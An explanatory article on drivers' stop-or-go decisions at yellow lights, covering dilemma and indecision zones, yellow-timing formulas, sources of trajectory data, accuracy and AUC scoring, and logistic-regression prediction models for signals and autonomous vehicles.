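# Predicting human drivers' stop-or-go decisions at yellow lights, and its use by autonomous vehicles and traffic operators

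## Yellow lights and the two meanings of "dilemma zone"

When a traffic light turns yellow, an approaching driver has about a second to choose between braking to a halt before the stop line and continuing through the intersection. Traffic engineers call this the stop-or-go decision, and they call the instant when green changes to yellow the onset of yellow. Drivers who meet the same light at the same speed and distance choose differently, so speed and distance alone don't determine the choice. Researchers therefore build models that predict it from a vehicle's trajectory, meaning its recorded position, speed and acceleration over time. A signal could use a good prediction to hold cross traffic briefly while a late car goes through, and an autonomous vehicle could use one to judge whether the car in front is about to brake.

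A driver's decision at a yellow light can lead to two kinds of crash. In a rear-end crash, the first driver brakes for the yellow, and the driver behind, who expected both cars to go through, hits the back of the first car. A right-angle crash usually begins with red-light running, which means entering the intersection after the signal has turned red. The late car meets cross traffic that has just received a green, and one vehicle strikes the side of the other. Persuading more drivers to stop should reduce right-angle crashes but may well increase rear-end ones. Chang, Xiang and Chou (2004), in *Interrelations between crash rates, signal yellow times, and vehicle performance characteristics*, put signal-related crashes at about 30 percent of all crashes on Maryland's state routes, but that category is broad, so the share that begins with a decision at yellow must be smaller.

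### What yellow means in law

Each US state writes its own law on entering an intersection during yellow. McGee, Moriarty and colleagues (2011) reviewed all fifty states' vehicle codes in *Guidelines for Timing Yellow and Red Intervals at Signalized Intersections*, a study for the national highway research programme. Thirty-seven states had a permissive law, which lets a driver enter at any time during yellow and still be crossing when the light turns red. Louisiana, Rhode Island, Tennessee and West Virginia had a strictly restrictive law, which lets a driver enter on yellow only if the car will clear the intersection before red. The other nine states allowed entry only where stopping was impossible or unsafe.

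Crossing the stop line half a second before red is legal in most of the country and almost certainly illegal in Tennessee. In the nine states with the "unless unsafe to stop" rule, it depends on whether the driver could have stopped, given the car's speed, distance and brakes. McGee and colleagues thought that this rule seldom conflicts with a permissive one in practice, and the arithmetic below supports their view as long as engineers have timed the yellow properly.

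The national standard for signals is the Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices for Streets and Highways*, which states must adopt as their own legal standard. The eleventh edition took effect in January 2024, and FHWA issued a corrected version in March 2026. Wisconsin DOT's *Highway Traffic Signals*, the state's edition of the manual's part on signals, gives the permissive reading of a steady yellow. Under this reading, the yellow warns that the green is ending and a red will follow, and the rules that applied under the green still apply while the yellow lasts.

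After the yellow, many signals briefly show red to every approach so that the intersection can empty. Manuals call this all-red interval the "red clearance interval." It protects drivers who entered lawfully at the very end of the yellow and still have to cross the intersection. Engineers avoid making it long because it takes green time away from everyone.

### The zone where a driver can neither stop nor go

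Gazis, Herman and Maradudin, three researchers at General Motors, published the first careful analysis of the problem in *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow* (1960). They showed that a badly timed signal could leave a law-abiding driver too close to stop safely and comfortably, but too far away to get through before red without speeding. They also showed where on the road this would happen.

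Take a car travelling at speed *v*. When the light turns yellow, the driver needs a reaction time *t* before the brakes begin to work, and in that time the car covers *v* × *t* at undiminished speed. It then slows at a constant deceleration *a*. The speed falls evenly from *v* to zero over *v*/*a* seconds, so the average speed while braking is *v*/2 and the braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*). Altogether:

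stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

A driver closer to the line than this cannot stop before it without braking harder than *a*. The expression does not include the length of the yellow, because the distance needed to stop depends only on the driver, the car and the road.

At a constant speed *v*, a car covers a distance of *v* × *Y* during a yellow that lasts *Y* seconds, so it reaches the stop line before red if it is closer than that when the yellow begins. If this distance is shorter than the stopping distance, the stretch of road between the two is the dilemma zone, where a driver can neither stop comfortably nor reach the line in time.

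Suppose a car is traveling at 20 m/s (72 km/h, or about 45 mph), its driver takes 1 second to react, and comfortable braking is 3 m/s². The car covers 20 m while the driver reacts and 66.7 m while braking, so it needs 86.7 m to stop. If it keeps its speed instead, it can reach the line during a 4-second yellow from up to 80 m away. The dilemma zone therefore runs from 80 to 86.7 m before the line, a stretch a little longer than a car. Lengthening the yellow to 4.33 seconds eliminates the zone, because the car can then reach the line from 86.7 m.

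The result is sensitive to speed, since the braking distance grows with the square of speed and the distance covered during yellow only in proportion to it. With the same driver and the same brakes:

| Approach speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance covered in a 4 s yellow | Dilemma zone | Shortest yellow with no zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 52.5 m | 60 m | none | 3.5 s |
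| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 86.7 m | 80 m | 80 to 86.7 m | 4.33 s |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 129.2 m | 100 m | 100 to 129.2 m | 5.17 s |

A driver caught in the zone might instead speed up. From 83 m away at 20 m/s, the driver would have to accelerate at about 0.7 m/s² for the three seconds left after reacting, and would cross the line at 22 m/s. Most cars can do that, but a driver already at the speed limit would break the law by doing it. This predicament interested Gazis and colleagues. They also pointed out that cars can accelerate less at higher speeds. A good car of the day could manage about half of *g* (the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s²) from rest, but only about 0.08 *g* at 65 mph.

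Their own requirement was stricter than reaching the line before red. The whole car had to be past the far side of the intersection by then, so it must also cover the width of the intersection and its own length. If these add up to 25 m, the 20 m/s car, which still covers 80 m in a 4-second yellow, must start no more than 55 m from the line. The dilemma zone then stretches from 55 to 86.7 m, almost five times as long as before, and removing it takes a yellow of 5.58 seconds. Much of the argument over whether a yellow is "too short" arises because people differ in which of these two requirements they have in mind.

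Gazis and colleagues also compared actual yellow times with the minimum from their formula at fifteen approaches, mostly on big roads around Detroit. Thirteen of the yellows were too short even on the most lenient assumptions, a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and braking at half of *g*, which they described as a very hard stop. A good part of the shortfall comes from the formula's strict requirement that a car be able to clear the intersection before the yellow ends. Eastbound on 12 Mile Road, where the limit was 45 mph, the yellow lasted 4.0 seconds, while the calculated minimum was 5.44 seconds, assuming an average reaction time and firm but tolerable braking. The minimum would be about 4.2 seconds if the car only had to reach the line.

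### How engineers set the yellow

Setting the distance covered during yellow equal to the stopping distance, and dividing both by *v*, gives the shortest yellow with no dilemma zone:

*Y* = *t* + *v* / (2*a*)

Most American agencies use the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE) version of this formula. On a slope, it adds a term for gravity to the deceleration, which lengthens the yellow by about 0.1 seconds for each percent of downgrade. The time to clear the intersection, which is the intersection's width plus the car's length, divided by speed, goes into the all-red interval. In the example, the yellow would last 4.33 seconds and the all-red 1.25 seconds. Where the law is strictly restrictive, engineers typically put all of the clearance time into the yellow, because drivers there must be out of the intersection before red.

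The formula is simple physics, but its inputs are conventions that have changed over time. According to McGee and colleagues, the 1965 edition of the ITE handbook suggested a deceleration of 15 ft/s² (4.6 m/s²), while guidance since 1982 has used 10 ft/s² (3.0 m/s²). At 45 mph, that change alone lengthens the yellow from 3.2 to 4.3 seconds. Engineers' revised idea of comfortable braking also changes where a dilemma zone begins, even if the road and the cars stay the same.

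To check the modern values, McGee and colleagues filmed more than 80 approaches in five states, collecting over 320 hours of video and data on about 7,500 vehicles. Based on the first driver to stop in response to each yellow, they concluded that 1.0 second and 10 ft/s² were still the right values. For speed, they recommended the 85th percentile, which is the speed that 85 percent of drivers do not exceed, or the speed limit plus 7 mph where nobody has measured it. On a road with a 45 mph limit, adding 7 mph gives a yellow of about 4.8 seconds, half a second longer than the formula gives for a driver at the limit.

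Half a second matters because the formula protects only drivers at or below the chosen speed. *A review of the yellow interval dilemma* (Liu, Herman and Gazis, 1996) confirmed that the 1960 formula can eliminate the dilemma for drivers approaching at the speed limit. At a light with a 4.33-second yellow, a driver going 25 m/s covers 108 m before red but needs 129 m to stop. That driver faces a 21 m dilemma zone, even though an engineer would call the signal correctly timed.

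Slow or long vehicles pose the opposite problem because they take longer to cross. A car at 10 m/s needs 2.5 seconds to cover the example's 25 m, twice as long as the faster car. The current ITE handbook therefore suggests considering the 15th percentile speed at wide intersections. McGee and colleagues add that using this lower speed makes sense for the all-red interval but not for the yellow. For intersections on state highways with heavy truck traffic, American road-design policy suggests planning for a truck at least 73.5 feet (22.4 m) long. The timing formula normally assumes a 20-foot vehicle, and at 20 m/s the extra length adds about 0.8 seconds.

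For the all-red interval, however, they allowed engineers to subtract a second from the calculated value. In their videos, drivers waiting on the cross street took about 1.1 seconds to start moving after their light turned green, and about 4.1 seconds to reach the nearest point where they could hit anyone. A driver who arrives still moving just as the light turns green has no start-up delay, so the shortened all-red gives less protection in that case.

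The official guidance is looser than the formula. Section 4F.17 of the national manual, as Wisconsin DOT reproduces it, requires agencies to set the length of the yellow using "engineering practices". It recommends a yellow of 3 to 6 seconds, with the longer values kept for faster approaches, and an all-red that does not normally exceed 6 seconds. The manual also bans signal displays that announce the yellow in advance, such as countdowns and flashing greens, because research has found that they increase crashes. Only warning beacons on signs ahead of the signal are exempt. Other countries set their own durations, and the next section gives Germany's.

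FHWA's *Yellow Change Intervals*, a two-page sheet for highway agencies, reports that appropriately timed yellows reduce red-light running by 36 to 50 percent and crashes by 8 to 14 percent. It also warns against making yellows too long, because drivers may come to treat the extra time as more green. This belief is common, but the observations in *Driver Response to the Amber Phase of Traffic Signals*, a 1961 paper on five intersections in three speed zones, did not support it. Five intersections is a small sample, and drivers' habits may have changed since, so the question remains open.

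Correcting the yellow timing still leaves at least half of the red-light running. Some of that will be due to speeding and some to inattention, but some comes from drivers who could have stopped safely and chose to go.

### The zone where drivers disagree

Suppose the signal in the example now has its 4.33-second yellow and 1.25-second all-red. A car at 20 m/s no longer has a dilemma zone, because from every point on the road the driver can either stop comfortably or reach the line before red. An observer who spent a month recording each car's distance from the line at the onset of yellow, and whether it stopped, would find that nearly all drivers close to the line go and nearly all drivers far from it stop. In between, the share who stop rises gradually with distance, and over a considerable stretch of road it is far from both zero and one hundred percent.

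Engineers define the indecision zone as the stretch of road where between 10 and 90 percent of drivers decide to stop when the light turns yellow. Wei, Qin and colleagues (2026) credit this definition to Zegeer and Deen (1978) in *VISTA-DZ*, a paper on predicting individual drivers' choices. McGee and colleagues trace the 10 and 90 percent boundaries to a 1974 ITE committee report, which they say Zegeer and Deen followed up by plotting stopping curves for five speed limits.

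Distances in metres are hard to compare across roads with different speeds, so later researchers used the time to the stop line, which is the distance to the line divided by the current speed. Bonneson and colleagues concluded in 2002 that the zone usually runs from about 5.5 to 2.5 seconds before the line. At 20 m/s that is 110 to 50 m, a strip 60 m long, while the original dilemma zone in the example was less than 7 m long. The *Traffic Control Systems Handbook*, an American reference work, puts the far edge at 4.5 to 5 seconds and the near edge at 2 to 2.5. Rakha and colleagues, who compared drivers by age and sex in 2008, put the near edge at 1.5 seconds, or 30 m in the example. These limits describe a population of drivers and vary between populations.

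Both zones are called the "dilemma zone". Engineers who want to be exact write Type I for the zone of Gazis and colleagues and Type II for the zone of disagreement, but many papers use the name without specifying the type. In the introduction to *VISTA-DZ*, for example, Wei and colleagues describe a car too close to stop comfortably and too far away to clear the intersection safely, which is Type I. But their model predicts whether a given driver will stop or go, and that question arises throughout the Type II zone, whether or not a Type I zone exists. It is clearer to call only Type I the "dilemma zone" and to call Type II the "indecision zone".

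The two zones need different remedies because they have different causes. A dilemma zone is a gap between two distances, and a longer yellow closes it. The indecision zone comes from differences among drivers, which remain however long the yellow lasts. McGee and colleagues state that this zone, also called Type II, will exist at the onset of every yellow, whatever the timing.

One reason is that the formula describes a single driver, while real drivers brake at different rates. In a 2007 experiment that McGee and colleagues review, drivers aged 18 to 35 slowed at an average of 14.4 ft/s² (4.4 m/s²), and drivers aged 65 and over at 12.3 ft/s² (3.7 m/s²). At 20 m/s with a 1-second reaction time, the average younger driver would need about 66 m to stop and the average older driver about 73 m, and individuals within each age group will differ by more than that. Drivers also don't know their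 distance to the line to the nearest metre, or how long the yellow will last.

The same problem can be described in terms of required deceleration, the constant braking that would stop the car exactly at the stop line. It equals speed squared divided by twice the distance to the line. At 110 m it is 1.8 m/s², and at 50 m it is 4.0 m/s². Both figures are somewhat higher once the distance covered during the driver's reaction time is subtracted. Stopping therefore changes gradually from easy to unpleasant across the indecision zone, and drivers differ in how hard they are willing to brake.

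A longer yellow can widen the range of distances at which drivers disagree about whether to stop. If the yellow in the example lasted 5 seconds, the car could reach the line from 100 m and could still stop comfortably from any distance beyond 86.7 m. Between the two, both choices would be safe and, under a permissive law, legal. The 1974 committee called the zone of disagreement the "option zone". Having two safe choices is much better for the driver than a dilemma, but it doesn't help the driver behind, who still has to guess whether the car ahead will stop.

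Both kinds of crash can start here even when the signal is correctly timed. If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the light turns yellow, the first might be 65 m from the line and the second 20 m behind it. The second car is then 85 m from the line and can reach it in 4.25 seconds, just within the 4.33-second yellow, so its driver decides to go. The driver in front is cautious and brakes at 4.4 m/s², which is firm but about average for the younger drivers in the 2007 experiment. Both drivers have behaved normally, but the second car will rear-end the first unless the second driver notices in time.

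In the right-angle case, a lone driver 100 m from the stop line who decides to go crosses it two thirds of a second after the red appears. The car leaves the far side of the intersection two thirds of a second after the all-red ends and the cross street gets its green. By the timings in McGee and colleagues' videos, a car that had been waiting at the cross street's stop line would still be well short of the conflict point, but a car arriving there at speed might not be.

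Field observations suggest that drivers differ by more than random variation around one shared rule. Chang and colleagues watched 732 drivers at nine Maryland intersections and sorted their responses into four types: normal stops, normal passes, "conservative" stops and "aggressive" passes. They found that the responses varied with both the characteristics of individual drivers and traffic conditions. Wei and colleagues, reviewing later work, report that drivers' thresholds for stopping vary in ways that age and sex do not explain. If that is right, a timing formula based on an average driver cannot predict what a particular driver will do, so signal systems and the cars behind need predictions for individual drivers.

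The accuracy of such predictions can be interpreted only if the share of test cases from the indecision zone is known. By definition, at least nine in ten drivers stop when they are beyond the zone's far edge, and at least nine in ten go when they are closer than its near edge. A rule that predicts "stop" for every car beyond the zone and "go" for every car closer than it will therefore be right for at least 90 percent of those cars, without using any information about their drivers. Cars inside the zone are harder to predict, and near its middle a rule based only on distance does little better than a coin toss.

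Current rules allow a narrow use of prediction. The national manual forbids agencies to vary the length of the yellow from one cycle to the next within a timing plan, so a controller may not extend it for one hesitant driver. But the same section permits a longer all-red in a cycle when detectors have picked up a vehicle that is predicted to run the red. The accuracy of these predictions depends first on the records of real decisions used to build the model.

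## Recording drivers' decisions and testing a model on them

A prediction model learns from examples of past decisions. To make each example, researchers take an approaching car's trajectory, use a signal record on the same clock to find when the light turned yellow, and label the example "stop" or "go" according to what the driver did.

Suppose a sensor logs a car's position ten times a second, and the signal's log gives the time of the change to yellow. At that time the car is 85 m from the stop line and travelling at 20 m/s, so the time to the stop line is 4.25 seconds and the required deceleration is 2.4 m/s². The car then stops at the line, so the label is "stop". If the signal's clock ran half a second ahead of the sensor's, the same lookup would find the car at about 75 m, and the required deceleration would be 2.7 m/s². The label would still be right, but the model would learn to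 associate it with the wrong distance and required deceleration.

Researchers also choose how much of the trajectory the model receives. Khoshkdahan, Laskov and Vinel (2026), in *Driver Behavior Estimation at Signalized Intersections Using a Physics-Constrained Decision-Conditioned Autoregressive Transformer*, predicted the decision from a single snapshot at the onset of yellow. Wei and colleagues gave VISTA-DZ about three seconds of motion, divided into 93 time steps, each with the distance to the stop line, speed and acceleration. They mostly describe these seconds as coming before the onset of yellow, but their formal definition of the input places them after it. Most drivers who are going to stop have begun to brake by three seconds into the yellow, so if the input does come after the onset, it already shows most of these drivers braking and leaves the model little to predict.

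### What each source records

Roadside video can capture many ordinary drivers in ordinary traffic. For *Predicting Driver Behavior during the Yellow Interval Using Video Surveillance*, Li, Jia and Shao (2016) set up two cameras at each of two Beijing intersections, one filming the approaching cars and the other the signal. Their software found 1,086 of the 1,165 vehicles in a manual count. They reported a success rate of 90 percent for speed and 79 percent for acceleration. The software calculated speed from a car's movement between two successive frames. Both cameras recorded 30 frames a second, so a 10 cm error in that movement becomes a 3 m/s error in speed unless smoothing removes it. One would expect a lower success rate for acceleration because it is calculated from the difference between two such speeds, each with its own error.

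Careful marking by hand is more accurate. For *Empirical Analysis and Modeling of Stop-Line Crossing Time and Speed*, researchers filmed from nearby buildings and marked each vehicle's position manually, with errors below 0.15 m and 0.1 seconds. A car at 20 m/s travels 2 m in 0.1 seconds, so the timing error is the larger of the two.

Ordinary traffic also produces many easy cases. In Beijing, drivers who went on were an average of 20 m from the stop line when the light turned yellow, and their average speed was 39 km/h. At that speed, the line was less than two seconds away, which is closer than where the indecision zone usually begins.

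Loop detectors, which are wire coils under the road surface, register each vehicle that passes over them, and most American signals already have them. *Evaluation of Signalized Intersection Safety Using Centracs System*, published in 2016 by Caltrans, California's transport department, used data from loops at three intersections on a highway near Minneapolis. One loop lay 400 feet (122 m) before the stop line and another at the line or about 50 feet (15 m) before it. In three months of data from each intersection, the researchers identified nearly 110,000 decisions to stop or go, too many to film and check by hand.

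But loops give only two points on the car's path. A single loop doesn't measure speed, so the researchers assumed that every vehicle occupied 25 feet, including the length of the loop, and divided that by the time the loop was occupied. By this method, a 73.5-foot truck crossing a 6-foot loop at 45 mph would appear to be going about 14 mph. They also assumed that no one changed lanes between the loops. The researchers acknowledge that the data may therefore miss drivers who swing round a stopping car and run the red. They preferred missing cases to mislabeling them, which is reasonable for counting, but the drivers missed this way are probably among the most aggressive.

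Roadside radar tracks a car continuously and measures its speed directly, day and night. It can't detect the signal's color, so that information has to come from the signal controller's log. A truck can also hide the car behind it from the radar. *A Review on Drivers Red Light Running Behavior Predictions* (2020) cites work that identifies red-light runners from radar trajectories, and other work based on enforcement cameras. These cameras usually photograph only violators. The Caltrans report mentions a set of about 47,000 violations from 11 intersections in Sacramento. Such a set can describe red-light runners in detail, but it includes no drivers who stopped, so a model can't learn from it to distinguish the two groups.

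A drone records every vehicle at an intersection at once, and drivers hardly notice it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn that visible equipment on the ground can change how people drive. Their dataset, *FLUID*, comes from drone video of three intersections in the Chinese city of Xuancheng. But a camera overhead cannot record the signal lights. For *SIND*, a dataset from one intersection in Tianjin, Xu, Shao and colleagues (2022) put a second camera on the pavement and used a shared synchronisation frame to align the two videos. Chen and colleagues set their cameras by a mobile phone's clock, with a precision of about a second. That may be precise enough for studying conflicts between vehicles, but not for studying yellow lights, because a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m in a second.

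Drone flights are also short. The FLUID drone could record for at most 30 minutes, which covers about ten yellows per approach at a signal with a three-minute cycle, like those in Beijing. Khoshkdahan and colleagues add that drone datasets such as SIND don't follow cars over a long enough distance, and on fast roads the indecision zone begins more than 100 m before the stop line.

Roadside and aerial recordings rarely show who is driving or whether the same driver appears more than once. To record many decisions by one known driver, researchers have to use an instrumented car or a simulator.

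### Three experiments with known drivers

For the Karlsruhe experiment, Khoshkdahan and colleagues used one Audi A6, one portable traffic light, and a straight road more than 300 m long with no other traffic. Thirty licensed drivers took part over eight days. After five to ten minutes to get used to the car, they made their main runs at an assigned speed of 40, 50 or 60 km/h, and some also drove at 70. The light turned yellow automatically when the car reached a preset distance, between 12 and 79 m away. Two of the researchers had driven the road beforehand to find the combinations of speed and distance that make a driver hesitate, and they assigned more of the runs to those combinations. The yellow lasted 3 seconds at up to 50 km/h, 4 seconds at 60 and 5 seconds at 70, the usual German timing. A car at 50 km/h would need a yellow of 3.3 seconds under the American values of 1 second for reaction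 and 3 m/s² for braking.

Drivers chose whether to stop or go in 392 of the 449 runs. In the other 57, the researchers had told them to stop regardless, to record harder braking.

Satellite positioning with corrections from a ground network located the car to within centimetres. The light was harder to control, because it turned yellow slightly after the software sent the command. A relay, a small computer and the lamp each took time to respond, and the positioning equipment reported the car's position slightly late. These delays averaged 142 milliseconds, in which a car at 70 km/h covers 2.8 m, and the wireless link added a further delay. In total, the yellow could appear when the car was up to 4.5 m closer to the light than intended. With an error that large, a driver at 60 km/h who should have seen yellow at 50 m would have seen it at 45.5 m, where stopping requires a deceleration of 3.1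 m/s² instead of 2.8.

To correct for this, the software sent the command early. At every update, it divided the distance left to the trigger point by the car's speed to get the time remaining, then subtracted the expected delay. If the delays total 0.2 seconds and the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the command goes out 4 m before the trigger point. This reduced the error to less than 30 cm. The remaining error came mainly from variations in the positioning equipment's delay that the researchers could not measure.

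The researchers placed the yellow exactly, but the drive wasn't natural. The drivers had no cross traffic and nobody behind them, and they could expect a yellow on almost every run, although the researchers inserted a run with a steady green to make the yellow less predictable. A driver who is waiting for a yellow will probably react faster than one who isn't expecting it. After each stop, the drivers rated how stressful the braking had been, which may have made them brake more carefully the next time. They stopped in 274 of the 392 free runs, or 70 percent, compared with 31 percent of drivers in Beijing. The distances and speeds differed too much for that gap to measure the effect of the setting.

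The larger of the two datasets that Wei and colleagues used for VISTA-DZ has 961 trajectories from 20 drivers, recorded in a driving simulator. *Investigating Personalized Driving Behaviors in Dilemma Zones* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in a study of four drivers. The volunteers drove with a game steering wheel in CARLA, an open-source simulator, and pressed one of two buttons on it to mark their decision as "stop" or "go". The researchers varied the starting speed at random, and chose the car's position and the remaining green time so that the light would probably turn yellow while the car was in the indecision zone. These hard cases are useful for training, but accuracy on them isn't comparable with accuracy in ordinary traffic.

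The button records when a driver decides, which a roadside camera can't do. On average, the four drivers pressed it 0.8 to 1.0 seconds after the light turned yellow. But pressing it is an extra task during a very quick decision, and it may make people decide earlier than they would on the road.

These four drivers ran the red in 36 of 120 approaches, or 30 percent. This rate is partly due to how Qin and colleagues counted violations. They attribute one driver's 53 percent rate to the car often being over the stop line when the red appeared, which counted as a violation even if the car was not fully in the intersection. The simulator may also have made drivers more willing to run the red, since a crash there hurts no one. But it could also bias them towards stopping. Khoshkdahan and colleagues object that people in a simulator feel neither the force of braking nor a true sensation of speed,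 and a driver who cannot feel a hard stop has less reason to avoid one.

The smaller dataset contains 172 trajectories from six drivers in a real car on a dead-end road in Riverside, California. The traffic light was inside the cabin. Someone switched it by hand to give drivers a difficult choice on most runs, so the situations in the data depend on that person's judgement. These drivers did feel the braking, but they didn't have to spot a distant light or deal with cross traffic. The data are also uneven, with 64 trajectories from one driver and nine from another.

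### Deciding what counts as a stop or a go

A driver stuck behind a stopping car has to stop as well, so that stop isn't evidence of the driver's preference. *Empirical Analysis and Modeling of Stop-Line Crossing Time and Speed* dealt with this by including only vehicles more than 5 seconds behind the one in front. The Caltrans study counted only the first vehicle to stop in a lane as a stop. Elmitiny, Yan and colleagues (2010), in *Classification analysis of driver's stop/go decision and red-light running violation*, instead recorded whether each car was leading or following, and found this to be among the most important predictors, along with speed and distance. A related dissertation, *Providing A Better Understanding For The Motorist Behavior Towards Signal Change*, found that drivers are more likely to run a red light when following another vehicle.

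Leaving out drivers who are following another car shows more clearly what drivers choose when no car ahead constrains them. But it also removes a large part of real traffic, and a model trained on the remaining data has no examples of how drivers react when the car in front goes through.

Some drivers change their minds. Li and colleagues measured acceleration two seconds after the onset of yellow. Among the drivers they labelled "go", at least one was braking at 2.7 m/s² at that point but then ran the red light. Among those labelled "stop", at least one was still accelerating at 2.7 m/s². The software measured acceleration poorly, so some of this may be error, but a driver who brakes and then decides to go would produce the same record. A label based on the outcome hides the driver's first intention, while a button press may record that intention and miss the change. The better label depends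 on the use. Signal control requires predicting whether the car will enter the intersection, while the driver behind needs to know whether it will brake at all.

The "go" class also combines lawful and unlawful entries. Xu and colleagues, following Chinese traffic law, counted a car that crossed the stop line after the onset of yellow and drove on as a yellow-light violation. They found 122 of these among cars, and 29 red-light violations. In most American states, the 122 would have been legal. A stop-or-go model puts all 151 in the same class, so predicting red-light running requires a separate label.

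The loop study used separate labels but had to infer them. It counted a vehicle as running the light if it reached the second loop faster than a threshold (10 or 20 mph, depending on the loop's position), and used the signal's colour at that moment to label it as running the yellow or the red. It also compared the vehicle's speed with that of the three vehicles ahead and checked whether it still had room to stop.

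### Scoring the predictions

Suppose a model has predicted 100 test decisions, in which 70 drivers stopped and 30 went, about the same proportions as in Karlsruhe:

| | Model predicted "stop" | Model predicted "go" |
|---|---|---|
| Driver stopped | 60 | 10 |
| Driver went | 3 | 27 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, here 87 percent. A model that always predicted "stop" would score 70 percent, because 70 of the 100 decisions were stops. Balanced accuracy corrects for this imbalance by averaging the success rates for stops and goes. The model is right for 60 of 70 stops (85.7 percent) and 27 of 30 goes (90 percent), so its balanced accuracy is 87.9 percent. The model that always predicts "stop" gets 50 percent.

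Precision is the share of "go" predictions that are correct, here 27 of 37, or 73 percent. It depends heavily on how common the predicted decision is. If only 10 of the 100 drivers had gone, the same success rates would give 9 correct "go" predictions and about 13 wrong ones, and precision would fall to 41 percent. For red-light running, which made up less than 1 percent of the decisions in the loop data, precision falls much further.

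The two kinds of error also have different consequences, which the 87 percent accuracy does not reflect. If a signal holds cross traffic whenever the model predicts "go", the 10 drivers who stopped despite that prediction cause false alarms and some delay on the cross street. The danger comes from the 3 who went when the model predicted "stop". For an autonomous vehicle following these drivers, the danger comes instead from the 10 who braked when the model predicted "go".

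All of these figures depend on a cutoff, because most models produce a probability of going and researchers count anything above some value, usually 50 percent, as "go". The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all cutoffs. The curve plots the share of goes predicted correctly against the share of stops wrongly predicted as "go" at each cutoff. The area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen driver who went had a higher predicted probability of going than a randomly chosen driver who stopped. The example has 30 × 70 = 2,100 such pairs, and a model that ranks 1,995 of them correctly has an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

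AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases, so a high AUC does not guarantee good decisions at a particular cutoff. It also does not show calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Li and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.921, but at their cutoff of 0.3 the model was right for 96.2 percent of one group and 65.3 percent of the other. They reported an overall accuracy of 83.2 percent. With 745 goes and 341 stops, the two rates would give 86.5 percent if the higher one belongs to the goes and 75 percent if it belongs to the stops, so the figures cannot all describe the same set of drivers.

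### Testing on new drivers and new roads

In a random split, researchers shuffle all the trajectories and set some aside for the test. Wei and colleagues trained on 768 of their simulator trajectories and tested on the other 193. Each driver contributed about 48 trajectories, so the model had typically trained on 38 from a driver before it was tested on that driver's other ten. This is a fair test of a model for a car that has already recorded its owner's driving. At a traffic signal, most drivers will be new to the model, so the relevant figure comes from a held-out-driver test, in which the model has trained on none of the test drivers' trajectories.

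Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran both tests. Their best model's accuracy fell from 92.4 percent with the random split to 87.9 percent on held-out drivers, although its AUC rose slightly. They attribute the drop in accuracy to the fact that the model could no longer use what it had implicitly learned about individual drivers. Each split had only about 150 test runs, so the difference could also be due to chance.

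Wei and colleagues held out each of their 20 simulator drivers in turn, but gave the model a profile of the held-out driver's past behaviour. This tests whether the model can use a new driver's history, which is easier than predicting the decisions of a driver with no recorded history. For the field data, they computed the profile from the driver's available trajectories and decisions. If these included the test runs, the profile contained some information about the decisions the model had to predict.

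A model needs a separate test on roads it was not trained on. At two of the three intersections in the Caltrans study, drivers were more likely to go through when a car in the next lane was doing so, and at the third they were slightly less likely. A model trained at the first two would therefore predict the wrong effect at the third, even if it had done well in tests on many new drivers. To detect this, researchers have to hold out whole intersections, which the Karlsruhe experiment could not do because it had only one road and one light. Wei and colleagues came closest to such a test by training on the simulator data and testing on the field data, but that changed the road, the car and the drivers all at once.

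## Predicting stop or go from the moment the light turns yellow

The simplest prediction models use only a car's speed and distance from the stop line, measured by a sensor when the light turns yellow, and quantities calculated from those two. At that instant the driver has not yet reacted. In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Yellow Timing at Signalized Intersections*, Rakha, El-Shawarby and Amer (2011) timed 24 drivers on a closed test road in Virginia. Those who stopped touched the brake pedal an average of about 0.73 seconds after the light changed. These models can make a prediction before the driver brakes, but they have to predict a choice the driver may not have made yet.

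### One car at the onset of yellow

If a car is travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) and is 40 m from the stop line when the light turns yellow, its time to the stop line is 40 / 16.7 = 2.4 seconds. The required deceleration is 16.7² / (2 × 40) = 3.5 m/s², slightly above the 3 m/s² that engineers treat as comfortable. With a 4-second yellow, the usual German value at this speed, the car could also reach the line 1.6 seconds before the light turns red.

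The figure of 3.5 m/s² understates how hard the driver must brake, because it leaves out reaction time. If the driver takes 1 second to react, the car covers 16.7 m at full speed and has 23.3 m left. Stopping in that distance takes 16.7² / (2 × 23.3), or about 6.0 m/s², twice the comfortable value. With the 0.73-second average reaction time from Virginia, the driver would still have to brake at 5.0 m/s².

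The size of this error depends only on the time to the stop line. Writing *T* for that time and *t* for the reaction time:

required deceleration = *v* / (2*T*)

real demand after reacting = *v* / (2(*T* − *t*))

A 1-second delay therefore multiplies the demand by 2.4 / 1.4, or 1.7, for the example car, but only by 1.26 for a car 4.8 seconds away. Required deceleration understates the difficulty most for cars close to the line. It can still be a useful input, because a model learns from data the value at which drivers switch from stopping to going. But a switch at 3.5 m/s² doesn't mean that drivers refuse to brake harder than that.

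### Logistic regression and its boundary

Most studies of the decision have used logistic regression. It adds up the inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

*g* = β₀ + β₁ × distance + β₂ × speed

P(go) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*))

The total *g* is the logarithm of the odds of going. The probability of going is 50 percent when *g* is 0, 90 percent when it is 2.2, and 10 percent when it is −2.2. Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the recorded decisions as likely as possible.

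For their two Beijing intersections, Li and colleagues estimated coefficients of −0.139 per metre of distance and +0.134 per km/h of speed. Each extra metre multiplies the odds of going by e^(−0.139), or 0.87. This is a 13 percent fall in the odds, though they describe it as a fall in the probability. A driver with an even chance of going would have a 46.5 percent chance from one metre farther back and a 20 percent chance from ten metres back. In this model, the probability of going at any given speed falls from 90 to 10 percent over 4.4 / 0.139, or about 32 m, which is the length of the indecision zone.

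The decision boundary is where the model gives stopping and going equal probability. On a graph of distance against speed, it is a straight line. In the Beijing model, each additional km/h moves it 0.96 m farther from the intersection. But stopping distance grows faster at higher speeds. With a 1-second reaction time and braking at 3 m/s², another km/h adds about 1.3 m at 40 km/h and 1.8 m at 60 km/h. A straight line may fit city traffic averaging less than 40 km/h well enough, but extending it to a fast road would be risky.

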